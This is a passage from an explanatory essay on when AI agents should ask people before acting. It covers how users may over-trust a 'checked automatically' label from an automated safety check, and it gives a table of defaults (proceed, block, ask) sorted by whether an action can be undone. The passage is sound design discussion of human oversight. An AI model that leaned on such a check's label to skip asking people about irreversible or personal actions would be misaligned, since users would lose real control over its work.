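Finally, people could also read too much into a label such as "checked automatically". At Anthropic's error rates the label would be informative, since it would cut the chance of harm about sixfold, whereas the padlock now barely changes it. But people might take it to mean that the work is correct or that the agent chose the best fare, which the check doesn't assess. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people made a similar mistake about a passed check.

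Mitchell and colleagues don't test such a label, and Anthropic's evaluations measured the check's errors but not what users believed about it, so the risk is a prediction from related findings. Researchers could test it by showing people the same harmful and harmless actions with and without the label, then recording which ones they approve and what they think the software checked. Designers could avoid the problem by marking only actions the check didn't approve, as Chrome now does with encryption.

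### Which decisions still need a person?

Irreversible actions are strong candidates for asking the user, because reviewing a mistake later can't correct it. Personal actions are too, because they depend on things only the user knows. So are unusual actions, because neither the user's past choices nor a check's performance on ordinary work is a reliable guide to them. Asking only about unusual actions would also keep prompts rare.

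| Action | Can software undo it? | What might the user know that software doesn't? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Yes, if it keeps the old version | Usually little | Go ahead, and show the changes at the end |
| Open a known phishing site | No, if the site captures a password | Nothing useful | Block it |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | Sometimes, through a refund | Whether they want it | Ask |
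| Email a professor | No, once it has been read | What they want to say | Show the text and ask |
| Delete records from a live database | Only if there is a backup | Whether anyone still needs them | Ask someone who knows the database |

Asking makes sense only if the user can answer. If an action is irreversible and neither the user nor the software can tell what it will do, the agent should refuse it or try it on a copy first.
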